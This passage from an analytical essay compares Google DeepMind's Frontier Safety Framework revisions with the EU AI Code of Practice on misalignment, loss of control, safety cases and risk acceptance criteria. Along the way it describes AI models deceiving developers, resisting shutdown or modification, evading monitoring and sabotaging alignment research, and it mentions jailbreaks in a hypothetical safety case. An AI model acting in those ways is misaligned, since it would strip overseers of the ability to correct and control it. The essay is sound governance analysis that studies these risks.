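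The new heading is less significant than it looks, because Google was already using the word "misalignment" in February. In a footnote to version 2.0, it explained that "our misalignment section" now covered most of the advanced risk from the old autonomy domain. The new description is broader, though, since a model can be hard to control without deceiving anyone.

The rest of the section became weaker in version 3.0. The change to monitoring is slightly smaller than it looks in the table, because Google DeepMind had also written elsewhere in version 2.0 that monitoring "may be applied" to models at Level 1. But it dropped version 2.0's firmer statement from version 3.0. The newer text also mentions monitoring only for internal deployments, so it doesn't cover a customer's high-stakes use of a Level 1 model.

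In version 2.0, Google said it expected safety cases in the future without promising them, but this still showed readers what evidence it thought a developer should have. Version 3.0 has no equivalent for a model that reaches only the instrumental reasoning levels, which is a similar loss.

Since February 2025, the framework had covered models that undermine human control. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) nevertheless reported that Google had updated the framework to account for new threats, including models that might try to stop people from shutting them down or modifying them.

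### The thresholds for AI research

Most of the new substance is in a different part of the framework. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google treated the CCLs for machine learning research and development purely as a misuse risk. It worried that someone would obtain a model that speeds up AI research and use it to build other dangerous models. In version 3.0, Google moved these CCLs from the misuse section to a section of their own.

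The framework now gives three reasons for concern about models that accelerate AI research. Their abilities "may indicate a heightened ability to undermine human control", companies may have an incentive to deploy them more widely, which raises the risk, and outsiders could still misuse them. A small edit to the reasoning about security also suggests concern about loss of control. In February, Google warned that unrestricted access to a model that can fully automate AI research could give "an actor" the means to reach much more powerful capabilities. In September, it changed "an actor" to "an actor (or AI systems)".

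Flynn and colleagues present this as part of Google's answer to misalignment. They argue that a model at these levels might act without direction. Its safety case must therefore cover the likelihood and consequences of misalignment as well as misuse.

Google also redefined the thresholds themselves, as it had done in version 2.0.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Can speed up, or has sped up, AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Has sped up AI progress substantially from historical rates |
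| Automation | Could automate the whole research process at a fraction of human labour costs | Can automate the whole process at a competitive cost | Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| Type of risk | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse and misalignment |

The automation threshold arguably became easier to apply, because Google can compare a model with teams it employs. The acceleration threshold became vaguer, because Google removed the numerical example. Google also removed the word "can", so a model now reaches this CCL only after it has accelerated progress, which is probably later than under the old wording. Alert thresholds should still give some warning before then.

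### The same three verbs

Appendix 1.4 of the Code defines loss of control as the risk that people will lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, self-improvement, and a model "autonomously creating or improving" other AI models.

Flynn and colleagues write that Google expanded the framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". The Code uses the same three verbs in the same order, also after the words "ability to". No phrase in the manipulation CCL matches the Code's wording this closely.

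Google DeepMind probably borrowed the verbs from the Code, deliberately or not. Google had signed the Code less than two months earlier, and the people preparing the announcement almost certainly knew its definitions. Coincidence is still possible, because AI safety researchers have long discussed whether an advanced system would let people correct it or switch it off, so at least two of the verbs are standard vocabulary.

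However, the phrase occurs only in the announcement. In the framework, Google writes about models that "undermine human control" and agents that become "difficult to control", much as it did in February. If Google had rewritten its thresholds to fit the Code, the Code's definition would probably appear in the framework, which is the document a regulator would check. The announcement has a wider audience, and Google may have used the Code's wording there because it seemed clearer than "instrumental reasoning".

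Even if the framework had matched the rules' definition of loss of control exactly, that would have settled little, because two organisations can adopt the same definition and still disagree about whether a particular model comes close to meeting it. Apollo Research argues that policymakers still lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of what loss of control means.

### What the Code requires for this risk

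The subject and one phrase match well, but the duty does not. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four specified risks and explain how they use those tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may use other criteria instead only for other systemic risks.

The instrumental reasoning levels partly achieve this. They describe capabilities, and a model that has reached Level 1 still has Level 2 above it. Google's researchers have also developed evaluations for stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities on which both levels depend. "Cannot rule out" may be hard to measure, but so is "severe scale" in Google's misuse CCLs.

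The larger problem is that version 3.0 sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for these CCLs. Google DeepMind says this is because they are exploratory and "intended for illustration only". If a model reached Level 2 but no other CCL, the company could, by its own definition, no longer rule out the model undermining human control even under monitoring. Yet version 3.0 contains no condition that the model would have to meet before release.

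Google also leaves misalignment out of its list of domains for which it has developed specific risk scenarios, again on the grounds that it is exploratory. That explanation is not very convincing, because Google also calls the manipulation CCL exploratory, and manipulation is on the list. Three of the four domains on Google's list correspond to the Code's specified risks, but the fourth is AI research instead of the Code's loss of control.

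### Whether the AI research thresholds can fill the gap

Google could argue that it meets the Code's requirement through its AI research CCLs, which do have acceptance criteria, recommended security levels and safety cases. The Code offers some support for this argument, because its definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models, and its list of dangerous capabilities includes the ability to automate AI research and development.

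If a company could set only one threshold for loss of control, automated AI research would also be a reasonable place to put it for practical reasons. A model that can do the work of a research team is likely to be good at planning and at understanding the systems around it, and it would need those skills to evade control. It would probably also have wide access to Google's computers and code.

But skill at AI research is a proxy for the danger, and a model could be dangerous without it. A model might be mediocre at designing experiments but very good at telling when it is being tested and at hiding changes in software. If a bank or a hospital gave it control of important systems, people could well lose the ability to direct it or shut it down. It would still not reach either of the AI research CCLs, because it would be nowhere near accelerating AI progress. The Code lists evading human oversight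 and automating AI research as separate dangerous capabilities, which suggests that it does not treat one as a substitute for the other.

The acceleration threshold also fits Measure 4.1 badly because the Code calls for tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and allows other measures only in addition. Whether AI progress has accelerated also depends on how many researchers use the model, how much computing power they have and how they organise their work. Google acknowledges this when it says it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" and not from one model alone. It also says that it may judge how close it is to these CCLs partly from information about its own research progress. That may be a sensible way to detect acceleration, but research progress depends as much on the company as on the model's capabilities.

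The automation threshold is a better fit, because it describes a capability and names a standard of comparison. But it is very high. A model that can replace any team working on AI capabilities at Google would be close to the most powerful system anyone has considered building, and loss of control could become a serious risk well before that. Google DeepMind seems to have reached this view by April 2026, when it merged the two domains in version 3.1 and turned Level 1 into a TCL, below the AI research CCLs, with its own acceptance conditions.

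The AI research thresholds therefore fill part of the gap, perhaps the most dangerous part, but they leave out models that could escape control without being good at AI research. The published framework did not meet the Code's requirements for loss of control, though Google may have given the AI Office a fuller version that covers these models.

### What Google's research explains

In April 2025, three months before the final Code, Google's researchers published a detailed account of their thinking, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It covers risks from AI that is roughly as capable as the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah helped to develop versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework, and Flynn and Dragan, who announced version 3.0, also co-wrote the paper.

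The paper sorts risks by what a developer can do about them. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. The paper defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and says that this "includes and supersedes" deception, scheming and unintended, active loss of control. It describes the category as broader than deception because it also covers a model that does harm without trying to hide it. This is a good explanation for why Google replaced "deceptive alignment" with "misalignment" five months later.

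It also explains why Google has no domain called loss of control. Shah and colleagues reject that category, which they take from the first International AI Safety Report, because it combines problems with different remedies. Someone might deliberately set a model free, which they count as misuse because the remedies resemble those for keeping terrorists from using AI to develop weapons. A model might escape control without anyone intending it, which is misalignment. Or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, which is a structural risk and outside the paper's scope.

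Version 3.0 follows this scheme. Its misalignment section covers unintended loss of control over models but not gradual loss of control. The Code does not make this distinction, so its definition is arguably wider. Google probably adopted the Code's name for the manipulation domain, but for misalignment it kept its researchers' categories where they differ from the regulators', which is consistent with research having shaped this part of the framework.

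The Code and Google's paper may also share a source, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio led the report and was one of the chairs of the working groups that drafted the Code, so the report's discussion of loss of control was available to the Code's drafters. Google's researchers had it too, but used it mainly to explain why they preferred another classification.

The paper also connects misalignment with AI research, because a misaligned model used for research could sabotage the results. According to the paper, AI systems may eventually help to align their successors, and sabotage would be especially hard to detect in that work because it would be new and difficult to check. The paper also warns that automated research could produce new capabilities before anyone has worked out how to make them safe. In version 3.0, Google makes the same connection and suggests safeguards that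 include limiting what the model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training. A footnote to that list cites the paper's chapter on misalignment.

Google would probably have expanded this part of the framework even without the Code. It had named misaligned AI as a future addition in May 2024, before any draft of the Code existed, and in February 2025 it listed a "broader approach" to the risks of AI research among its plans. Drafts of the Code could still have influenced both version 2.0 and the April paper.

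### Why the commitments became weaker

Research less readily explains why Google made the section "illustrative only". In April, Shah and colleagues wrote that the argument from inability, the simplest kind of safety case, was appropriate for current models but "may stop applying soon". A developer who believes this has more reason to prepare the next argument, which depends on monitoring and control evaluations. But Google removed both the control evaluations and the firm statement about monitoring.

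One possible reason is growing doubt about monitoring. Google DeepMind had said in February that it did not expect automated monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term, and the phrase "an effective mitigation" may have come to seem too confident. That would justify describing monitoring more cautiously, but not making it optional, since doubts about one safeguard are normally a reason to add others.

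Google may also have thought that the AI research section now covered misalignment. It partly does, because the section applies safety cases and acceptance criteria to it for the first time. But neither applies to a model that reaches only the instrumental reasoning levels.

The Code may be another reason. Signatories undertake to implement the measures in their frameworks and to assess periodically whether they have done so. A confident sentence about monitoring was part of a voluntary policy in February, but by September a similar sentence might have become something the AI Office could one day ask Google to demonstrate. The words "illustrative only" make that much less likely. This is speculation, and Google has not given any such reason, but it fits the removal, in the same revision, of the sentence about halting deployment or development.

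If this is right, Google took wording for its announcement from the Code, but the Code also discouraged it from making firm promises in the framework. The evidence for the borrowed wording is stronger. Either way, on loss of control, the subject and the announcement's wording closely match the Code, while the duties match only weakly. The subject comes more from Google's own research than from the Code. If Google had revised this section mainly to comply, it would have started with the acceptance criteria, which it left out.

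## Safety cases and large internal deployments

In version 3.0, Google dropped the safety cases it had outlined for misaligned models, but it now requires one before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches one of the AI research CCLs, as well as before release. Safety cases are older than the EU Code, so the question is whether the law explains why Google now requires them in more situations.

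### What a safety case is

A safety case is a written argument that something is safe enough for a particular use, laid out so that others can check it. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill many people, such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators after fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must work out what could go wrong, explain what will prevent it and provide evidence. A regulator then accepts or rejects the argument.

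If a Gemini model reached the cyber CCL and Google wanted to release it, Google might argue that the model refuses almost all requests for help with an attack, that jailbreaks (tricks for getting around the refusals) are hard to find, and that staff usually notice and block a new one within days. Google would conclude that an attacker would rarely get enough help to cause severe harm. Each step needs its own evidence, such as refusal tests for the first and several hundred hours of attempted jailbreaks by experts for the second. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether the experts were as skilled and patient as a criminal gang would be.

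In Google's version, unlike the British one, the reviewer is a "governance function" inside the company that wants to release the model. An outside review of the framework's next version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

### The procedure in version 3.0

Google DeepMind begins by developing the safeguards and the safety case together. The safeguards may include further safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, identity checks on users and rewards for people who report flaws. Staff test them and write up the results as a safety case. For a misuse CCL, the argument can take into account:

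- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk, for example according to refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks
- how likely and how harmful misuse would be, and whether the model might improve or the safeguards might fail after the assessment
- how large and how public the deployment is
- what other publicly available models can do, and how well their developers protect them
- how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and with what results.

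The governance function then reviews the safety case for each CCL the model has reached. Google will release the model only if the reviewers find that the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

After release, Google may revise the safety case if its monitoring shows a need, and material changes go back to the governance function. Google DeepMind made a firmer promise in version 2.0, where it wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through further adversarial testing and changes to its threat models. But version 2.0 did not explicitly require a second review of material changes.

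### Why the Code did not introduce the method

Version 2.0 already had the same basic procedure. When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) called this a "more rigorous safety mitigation process" for models that reach a misuse CCL.

An early draft of the Code is unlikely to have influenced version 2.0. Google explains in a footnote that it derived the process from "Deployment Level 2" in version 1.0, which predates every draft of the Code, and decided that the process was worth applying to all CCLs.

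Google's references also point to a different source, the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Version 2.0 links to the institute's template for inability arguments as an example of a safety case, and Google also thanks the institute for its input.

The term "safety case" does not appear in the Code's safety chapter, including its glossary and appendices. If Google had designed this part of the framework around the Code, it would probably have used the Code's name for the equivalent document, "Safety and Security Model Report".

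The Code does seem to have influenced what goes into a safety case. In version 2.0, Google mentioned only the likelihood and consequences of misuse. In version 3.0, it added improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, and the chance of its mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin for the same two problems, and the European Commission's text uses the same three words, in the same order, for the second. This phrase is in the framework itself, unlike the borrowed phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model. Google probably kept its own method and added some of the Code's concerns.

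### From general availability to any external release

Version 2.0 required a review only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Google often releases Gemini models as previews first. A preview that Google did not intend for production use would not have needed a review, however many people used it, and neither would a release limited to selected customers.

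In version 3.0, Google replaced "general availability deployment" with "external deployments". Flynn and colleagues write that Google conducts safety case reviews "prior to external launches", as if this were existing practice rather than a change. Google may have already been reviewing previews and wanted the text to reflect that.

The Code explains the new wording better than Google's research does, because the research contains no comparably specific reason for the change. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, with no general exception for previews. If the framework had let Google wait until general availability to review a safety case, Google could have put a dangerous model on the European market as a preview before that review.

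The new wording may cover more than the Code requires, because a private trial with a few testers is an external deployment but may not count as placing a model on the market. To allow for such trials, version 3.1 lets Google DeepMind skip the capability tests for a low-risk external deployment when the governance function would accept the risk even if the model had reached a CCL. The reviewers would still need a safety case that assumed the model had reached it.

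### Deployment inside Google

Under version 2.0, Google could have used a model throughout the company to automate AI research without writing a safety case, as long as it did not make the model generally available. Version 3.0 requires a safety case review before "large scale internal deployments" of models that reach the AI research CCLs. The safety case covers misalignment as well as misuse, so Google also considers whether the model itself could get around the safeguards.

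This is the more significant of the two extensions, but it has limits. Version 3.0 does not define "large scale". It also requires no review for further development, so training can continue while the safety case is unfinished or even after reviewers have rejected it. The requirement also excludes the misuse CCLs, so any number of Google employees could use a model without a safety case even if it could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. Google defended this exclusion in version 3.1, arguing that background checks and access restrictions were enough to deal with misuse by insiders.

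The acceleration CCL has a further problem that the automation CCL avoids. A model reaches the acceleration CCL only after it has sped up AI progress, most likely inside Google. By then, the large internal deployment that was supposed to wait may have been running for months, unless an alert threshold prompted an earlier review.

In April 2026, Google replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers internal uses that could enable severe threats. Google's examples are building security infrastructure and automating AI research. This is a better test because a model that rewrites its successor's training code for ten engineers is much more dangerous than one that summarises meetings for the whole company.

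### The justification that the Code requires

The Code's closest equivalent to a safety case is Measure 7.2, which requires a signatory to justify its decision to proceed with a model.

| | Safety case in version 3.0 | Justification under Measure 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need one | Models that reach a misuse or AI research CCL | Models with systemic risk that a signatory places on the market |
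| Who reads it | A governance function inside Google | The AI Office |
| Whether the reader must approve | Yes | No |
| What it explains | How Google has reduced the severe risks | Why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would stop holding, and how the company decided to proceed |
| When it changes | Google may revise it after monitoring | The signatory must revise it if something materially undermines it |

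A good safety case would supply much of the justification that Measure 7.2 requires, but Google could not satisfy the measure with safety cases alone. A model below every CCL, for example, needs no safety case, but the Code still requires a detailed explanation of why its risks are acceptable. Google is in effect arguing that such a model is not capable enough to pose unacceptable risks. That may be a good argument, but the framework does not put it through the review that a safety case receives.

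The Code also calls for developers to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. In the cyber example, Google might have to state that its argument depends on blocking new jailbreaks within a week. If a jailbreak then worked for a month, it would be clear that the argument needed to be reassessed. Version 3.0 does not require a safety case to state such conditions in advance, although Google says its process should detect changes that invalidate the assessment.

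Google's procedure is stricter than the EU code's only on approval. Under the code, the AI Office normally receives the justification by the time the model goes on the market, but the signatory doesn't have to wait for the office's consent. Google's reviewers can stop a release, even if they are not independent of the company.

### What the law says about internal use

The Code covers a developer's own use of its models. Its glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors". Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with development, release or use only if the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory's report to the AI Office must also describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models.

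But the Code ties its fixed deadlines to release, with the full assessment and the report due before the model goes on the market. Until then, a signatory must run lighter tests at points it chooses and do more if the results warrant it. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months before completing a full assessment. Google's promise to review a safety case before large internal deployments is more definite about timing than the Code, though it covers fewer risks and does not cover development.

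California's SB 53 is closer to Google's wording. It requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight. Both SB 53 and version 3.0 cover external deployment and large-scale internal use, and neither defines how large that scale is, but SB 53 does not require a safety case. Google may have been preparing for the bill, but the similarity could also come from a shared view of which internal uses matter.

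### Whether research explains the internal reviews

Google's new requirement extends reviews to internal use only for the AI research CCLs, where its argument about misaligned models is strongest. This scope fits the argument by Flynn and colleagues that a misaligned model could do harm through AI research inside Google before any public launch. The Code's rule on internal use applies to all four specified risks, so a company that mainly wanted to comply would have had reason to cover internal use for CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation too.

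Google's earlier plans offer only limited support for the research explanation. In version 2.0, Google said that the AI research CCLs might require further measures, beyond security and deployment safeguards, to help "safety measures and social institutions" keep up with faster AI development, but it did not mention reviews of internal deployments. The plan shows that Google was thinking about the wider effects of automated research, but not that it had already decided on this change.

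Research is a better explanation for the internal reviews than the law, because neither the Code nor California's coming rules required a safety case and an approval before the deployment begins. The rules may still have made the change more urgent, since Google had just signed the Code, which covers internal use, and California was about to regulate internal use too. The Code better explains the change from general availability to external deployment. The evidence for either motive would be stronger if the internal reviews had burdened Google at the time, but the research CCLs are so high that the company could expect not to have to carry one out for a while.

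### Safety cases and Gemini models

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro, the first major model it released under version 3.0, had reached none of the CCLs, so the framework did not require a safety case for it. Google's report on the model presents test results and explains why they fall short of the thresholds. This reasoning is closer to an inability argument than to an argument about safeguards.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, still seems to be below the AI research CCLs. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and although some parts of the work were becoming automated, people remained involved. So the requirement for a safety case before large or high-risk internal deployments has probably not yet applied to a Gemini model.

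Google is more likely to have needed a safety case for cyber attacks. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) reported that Argon went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google withheld it from the public to avoid misuse by hackers, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This does not prove that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, because Google also applies safeguards to models below the CCLs. If it had, the change in wording would have mattered, because version 2.0 would have allowed this limited release without a review, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 would not.

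Google's report on Argon also covers much of the evidence that a misuse safety case would need. It evaluates how well the safeguards cover cyber and CBRN misuse and how well they resist jailbreaks. A separate loss-of-control assessment states its scope and key assumptions, which a reader would need to judge when its conclusions might stop holding.

The Argon report's terms are closer to the Code's than to the framework's. Google called its report on Gemini 3 Pro a "Frontier Safety Framework Report", but this one is a "Safety & Security Report", which is almost the Code's term for the document that contains the Measure 7.2 justification. The chapter on loss of control uses the Code's name for that risk, whereas version 3.1 of the framework calls the domain "ML R&D and Misalignment". The report may well be a public counterpart to the one Google must give the AI Office.

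Google has not promised to publish its safety cases. Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its mitigation plans, but these are materials for a safety case, not necessarily the argument that the governance function accepted. The Code does not require Google to publish that argument in full either, because signatories need to publish only summaries. The lack of published safety cases is becoming more important, particularly for cyber attacks. On 28 October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's strongest model yet and described its cybersecurity capabilities as state-of-the-art.

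## Criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable

To approve a safety case, Google's reviewers need some idea of how much risk is too much. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind expected the safety case to be "adequate" and to show that safeguards had minimised the risk "to an appropriate level", without elaborating. The word "acceptable" does not occur in that version but occurs thirteen times in version 3.0, including seven times in a new section headed "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria". "Unacceptable" occurs twice in version 3.0.

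The EU Code requires signatories to describe and justify their "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The Framework's heading appears to address this requirement, but the conditions under it fit the Code much less well.

### The four cases in version 3.0

Google DeepMind sorts models by the critical capability levels (CCLs) they have reached. If a model has reached none, the company treats its severe risk as acceptable for both further development and release, reasoning that the model lacks the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. The company may still add safeguards, but this criterion doesn't depend on them. Its soundness therefore depends on whether the thresholds are in the right place and whether the tests bring out what the model can do.

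For a model that has reached a misuse CCL, such as the one for cyber attacks, Google lists two conditions. The safeguards must have reduced the risk of severe harm to a level Google considers appropriate, and the model's weights must be secure enough. The safeguards condition applies only to external release, so a model still in training has to meet only the security condition. Google normally judges security by the level it recommends for the CCL. It can also decide that its security is adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

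If a model has reached one of the AI research CCLs, Google also applies the safeguards condition before large internal deployments. In these cases, it considers how the model tends to behave and doesn't list competitors' models among its considerations for deployment. That makes sense, because a misaligned model inside Google would be no less dangerous if a competitor had one too. Google sets no criteria for the misalignment CCLs, which it calls illustrative.

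The conditions are looser than they appear. Google introduces them with "if, for example", so it could presumably accept a risk on grounds it has not listed. The condition on safeguards is partly circular, because Google deems the risk acceptable if it is at an appropriate level, and decides that partly by considering "whether the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level". Google also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It calls proportionality the central concept and wants to balance safety with innovation.

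The words "for example" weaken the rules on release less than those on security. Even if Google accepted a risk on a ground that the framework doesn't list, it would still have to complete a safety case review before any external release of a model at a misuse CCL. Google makes no equally firm statement about security, where even the levels it takes from RAND are recommendations.

### What Commitment 4 requires

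Commitment 4 of the European Commission's Code requires a signatory to decide in advance how it will judge risks. For each specified risk, the signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

In an invented example, a developer sets three tiers for cyber attacks. A tier 1 model can help an amateur run a known attack, a tier 2 model can find and exploit new flaws in a well-defended company's systems, and a tier 3 model can carry out a whole campaign against a power grid by itself. A developer whose model is at tier 2 needs to have defined tier 3, or something like it, to mark the point at which its present safeguards would stop being enough.

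The signatory must also justify why its use of the tiers keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Its safety margin must allow for capabilities that tests may have missed, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. For instance, a developer with the invented tiers might put its tier 2 safeguards in place while the model still scored somewhat below tier 2.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that it soon will not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again before going any further. It may also have to withhold, restrict or recall the model.

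In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos describes the tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because a company has to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable instead of using its discretion around launch. But he points out that the Code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation is stricter, because the American regulator sets the limit itself, at less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. The Code contains no such number for Google to adopt, and it allows signatories to express their risk estimates in words.

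### How much of Commitment 4 version 3.0 meets

| The Code's requirement | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Capability tiers for each specified risk | CCLs for CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation, but only partial coverage of loss of control |
| Measurable tiers | Google measures proxies, and defines the misuse CCLs by expected harm "at severe scale" |
| At least one tier that the model has not reached | One CCL for each kind of misuse, so none remains once a model reaches it |
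| A justification | A sentence on models below every CCL, and a general appeal to proportionality |
| A safety margin | Alert thresholds below the CCLs, and some allowance for safeguards that fail |
| A judgement of the overall risk | No separate test, because Google reviews each CCL the model has reached |
| Proceeding only if the risk is acceptable | A firm rule for external release and large internal deployments, but not for development |

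Google had no difficulty meeting the requirement for an unreached tier in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared several developers' policies with the Code, recorded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one cyber CCL without reaching the CCL itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. But version 3.0 had only one cyber CCL, so once a model reached it, Google would have to define a higher tier to satisfy Measure 4.1. Version 2.0 had two cyber CCLs. Google had not designed them as successive steps, but merging them did not bring the framework closer to a system of tiers.

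Google also made the cyber threshold harder to measure. In version 2.0, a model reached the "cyber uplift" CCL if it significantly assisted high-impact attacks and cut their cost by "an order of magnitude or more", compared with using the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, the model has to provide enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Flynn and colleagues say that Google sharpened its definitions to pick out the most critical threats. Harm is arguably a better basis for a threshold than cost, but it is much harder to estimate. Google would more likely have kept the number if the Code's demand for measurable tiers had guided this part of the revision.

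### A dangerous model with a less protected competitor

To see the effect of the criteria, suppose a new Gemini model reaches the cyber CCL. A competitor's model is just as good at cyber attacks, has been publicly available for months, and has much weaker safeguards.

The competitor's model does not affect whether Gemini has reached the CCL, because Google measures that against a world without generative AI. But when Google assesses Gemini's safeguards, it can take into account what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

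Some invented figures show how much a competitor's model could affect the decision. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe cyber attack would be 2 percent without generative AI, and the competitor's model has raised it to 6 percent. If Gemini were the only such model, releasing it with its planned safeguards would raise the chance from 2 to 4 percent. But attackers already have an easier tool, so releasing Gemini raises the chance only from 6 to 6.2 percent. If Google's reviewers would tolerate an increase of up to half a percentage point, Gemini passes only if they take the competitor's model into account.

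The comparison would not make release automatic, because it is one consideration among several and the reviewers must still find the safety case adequate. Google's example is a competitor whose safeguards are less effective than its own, so Google is not suggesting that it could release Gemini without safeguards. But having better safeguards than a poorly protected model is not a demanding standard.

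The comparison with a competitor can have a larger effect on security decisions. Google recommends RAND's security level 2 for a model at the cyber CCL. If the competitor protects its model weights less well than that, Google could match the competitor's security and still judge its own adequate.

Under version 2.0, Google could already lower the recommended security for a model if it was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, the comparison with other models depends instead on whether their developers protect them less well, and it covers safeguards on release as well as the security of the weights.

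At the same time, Google removed a broader reservation from version 2.0, which had warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A signatory to the Code could hardly have kept that warning, because signatories make the Code's commitments regardless of what their competitors do. The deletion is therefore some evidence that Google was adapting the framework to the Code. But Google replaced this general condition about competitors with specific ones, which are more likely to affect a decision about a particular model.

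### Whether the Code leaves room for the comparison

A serious argument for Google's approach is that, if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, keeping Gemini off the market protects almost nobody and deprives network defenders of a useful tool.

Parts of the Code support this reasoning. It suggests market analyses of other models' capabilities as a source of information about a risk, and signatories must consider the information they gather when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Its description of cyber offence also includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. Google could argue that Gemini does not significantly lower a barrier that a competitor has already removed.

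The wording of Measure 4.1 supports the opposite view, because the test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. In the invented example, Gemini would add 2 percentage points of risk if the competitor's model did not exist, and it is not obvious that this risk stops stemming from Gemini because another model poses it too. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also covers those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the Act, several equally capable models can therefore carry systemic risk at the same time, and a developer is not excused because a competitor released a comparable model first.

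The comparison is also unstable. If the competitor repaired its safeguards so well that its model no longer added to the danger, Gemini would be adding 2 percentage points to the risk instead of 0.2, even though Gemini had not changed. Google could name the repair or withdrawal of the competitor's model under Measure 7.2 as an obvious condition that would undermine its justification. The problem is smaller if anyone can download the competitor's weights, since nobody can recall all the copies. Each release could also make the next one easier to justify, until several poorly protected models are available and no developer regards its own as the problem.

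The Code sets strict terms for comparisons between models. A signatory can skip some duties if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Google could use a competitor's model as the reference only if it had access to all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. There must also be no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Weak safeguards on a model with dangerous cyber abilities would be such grounds.

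The Code's security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This is much the same reasoning as Google's. But the exemption doesn't apply if the better model is only available through a website, or if the two models are equally capable. They are equal in the hypothetical case, so Google would have to meet the Code's security requirements in full, however badly the competitor protected its weights.

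The Code therefore probably lets Google use a competitor's model as evidence of how much risk a release would add, if Google justifies the conclusion to the AI Office and keeps a safety margin. It probably does not let Google adopt the competitor's standards as its own. On security, Google's criteria allow something that the Code does not. This was still true in April 2026, when Google DeepMind dropped "for example" from the criteria in version 3.1 but kept the comparisons.

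### The missing sentence about stopping

Google wrote in version 2.0 that if the available safeguards were not good enough, its response plan might involve "putting deployment or further development on hold" until it could apply adequate ones. It deleted this sentence in version 3.0.

This is the strongest evidence in the criteria that Google did not revise them mainly to comply. The sentence was the closest that version 2.0 came to Measure 4.2. Anyone revising the framework to match the Code would probably have strengthened the sentence, for instance by changing "may" to "will".

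The deletion matters less than it first seems, however, because a response plan that "may involve" a halt does not promise one. For releases, the safety case review serves the same purpose more firmly. The deletion matters more for development. The new criteria imply that continuing to train a model with badly protected weights would pose an unacceptable risk, but Google does not say that it would stop. Measure 4.2 explicitly covers development as well as release.

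METR seems to regard the new criteria as a replacement for the deleted sentence. Its March survey of developers' safety policies (METR, 2025) quoted that sentence as Google's condition for halting deployment. The December edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), instead gives the acceptance criteria, under the headings for halting deployment and for halting development. Including them under the development heading is generous. Google's criteria describe only when it may go ahead, so readers have to infer when it would not. Microsoft's policy, which METR quotes under the deployment heading, says that the company "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

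Google may have thought that the criteria made the old sentence redundant. Or, as with monitoring, it may have avoided wording that the AI Office could hold it to. Neither explanation supports the view that the Code made the framework stricter on this point.

### Whether ordinary risk management explains the language

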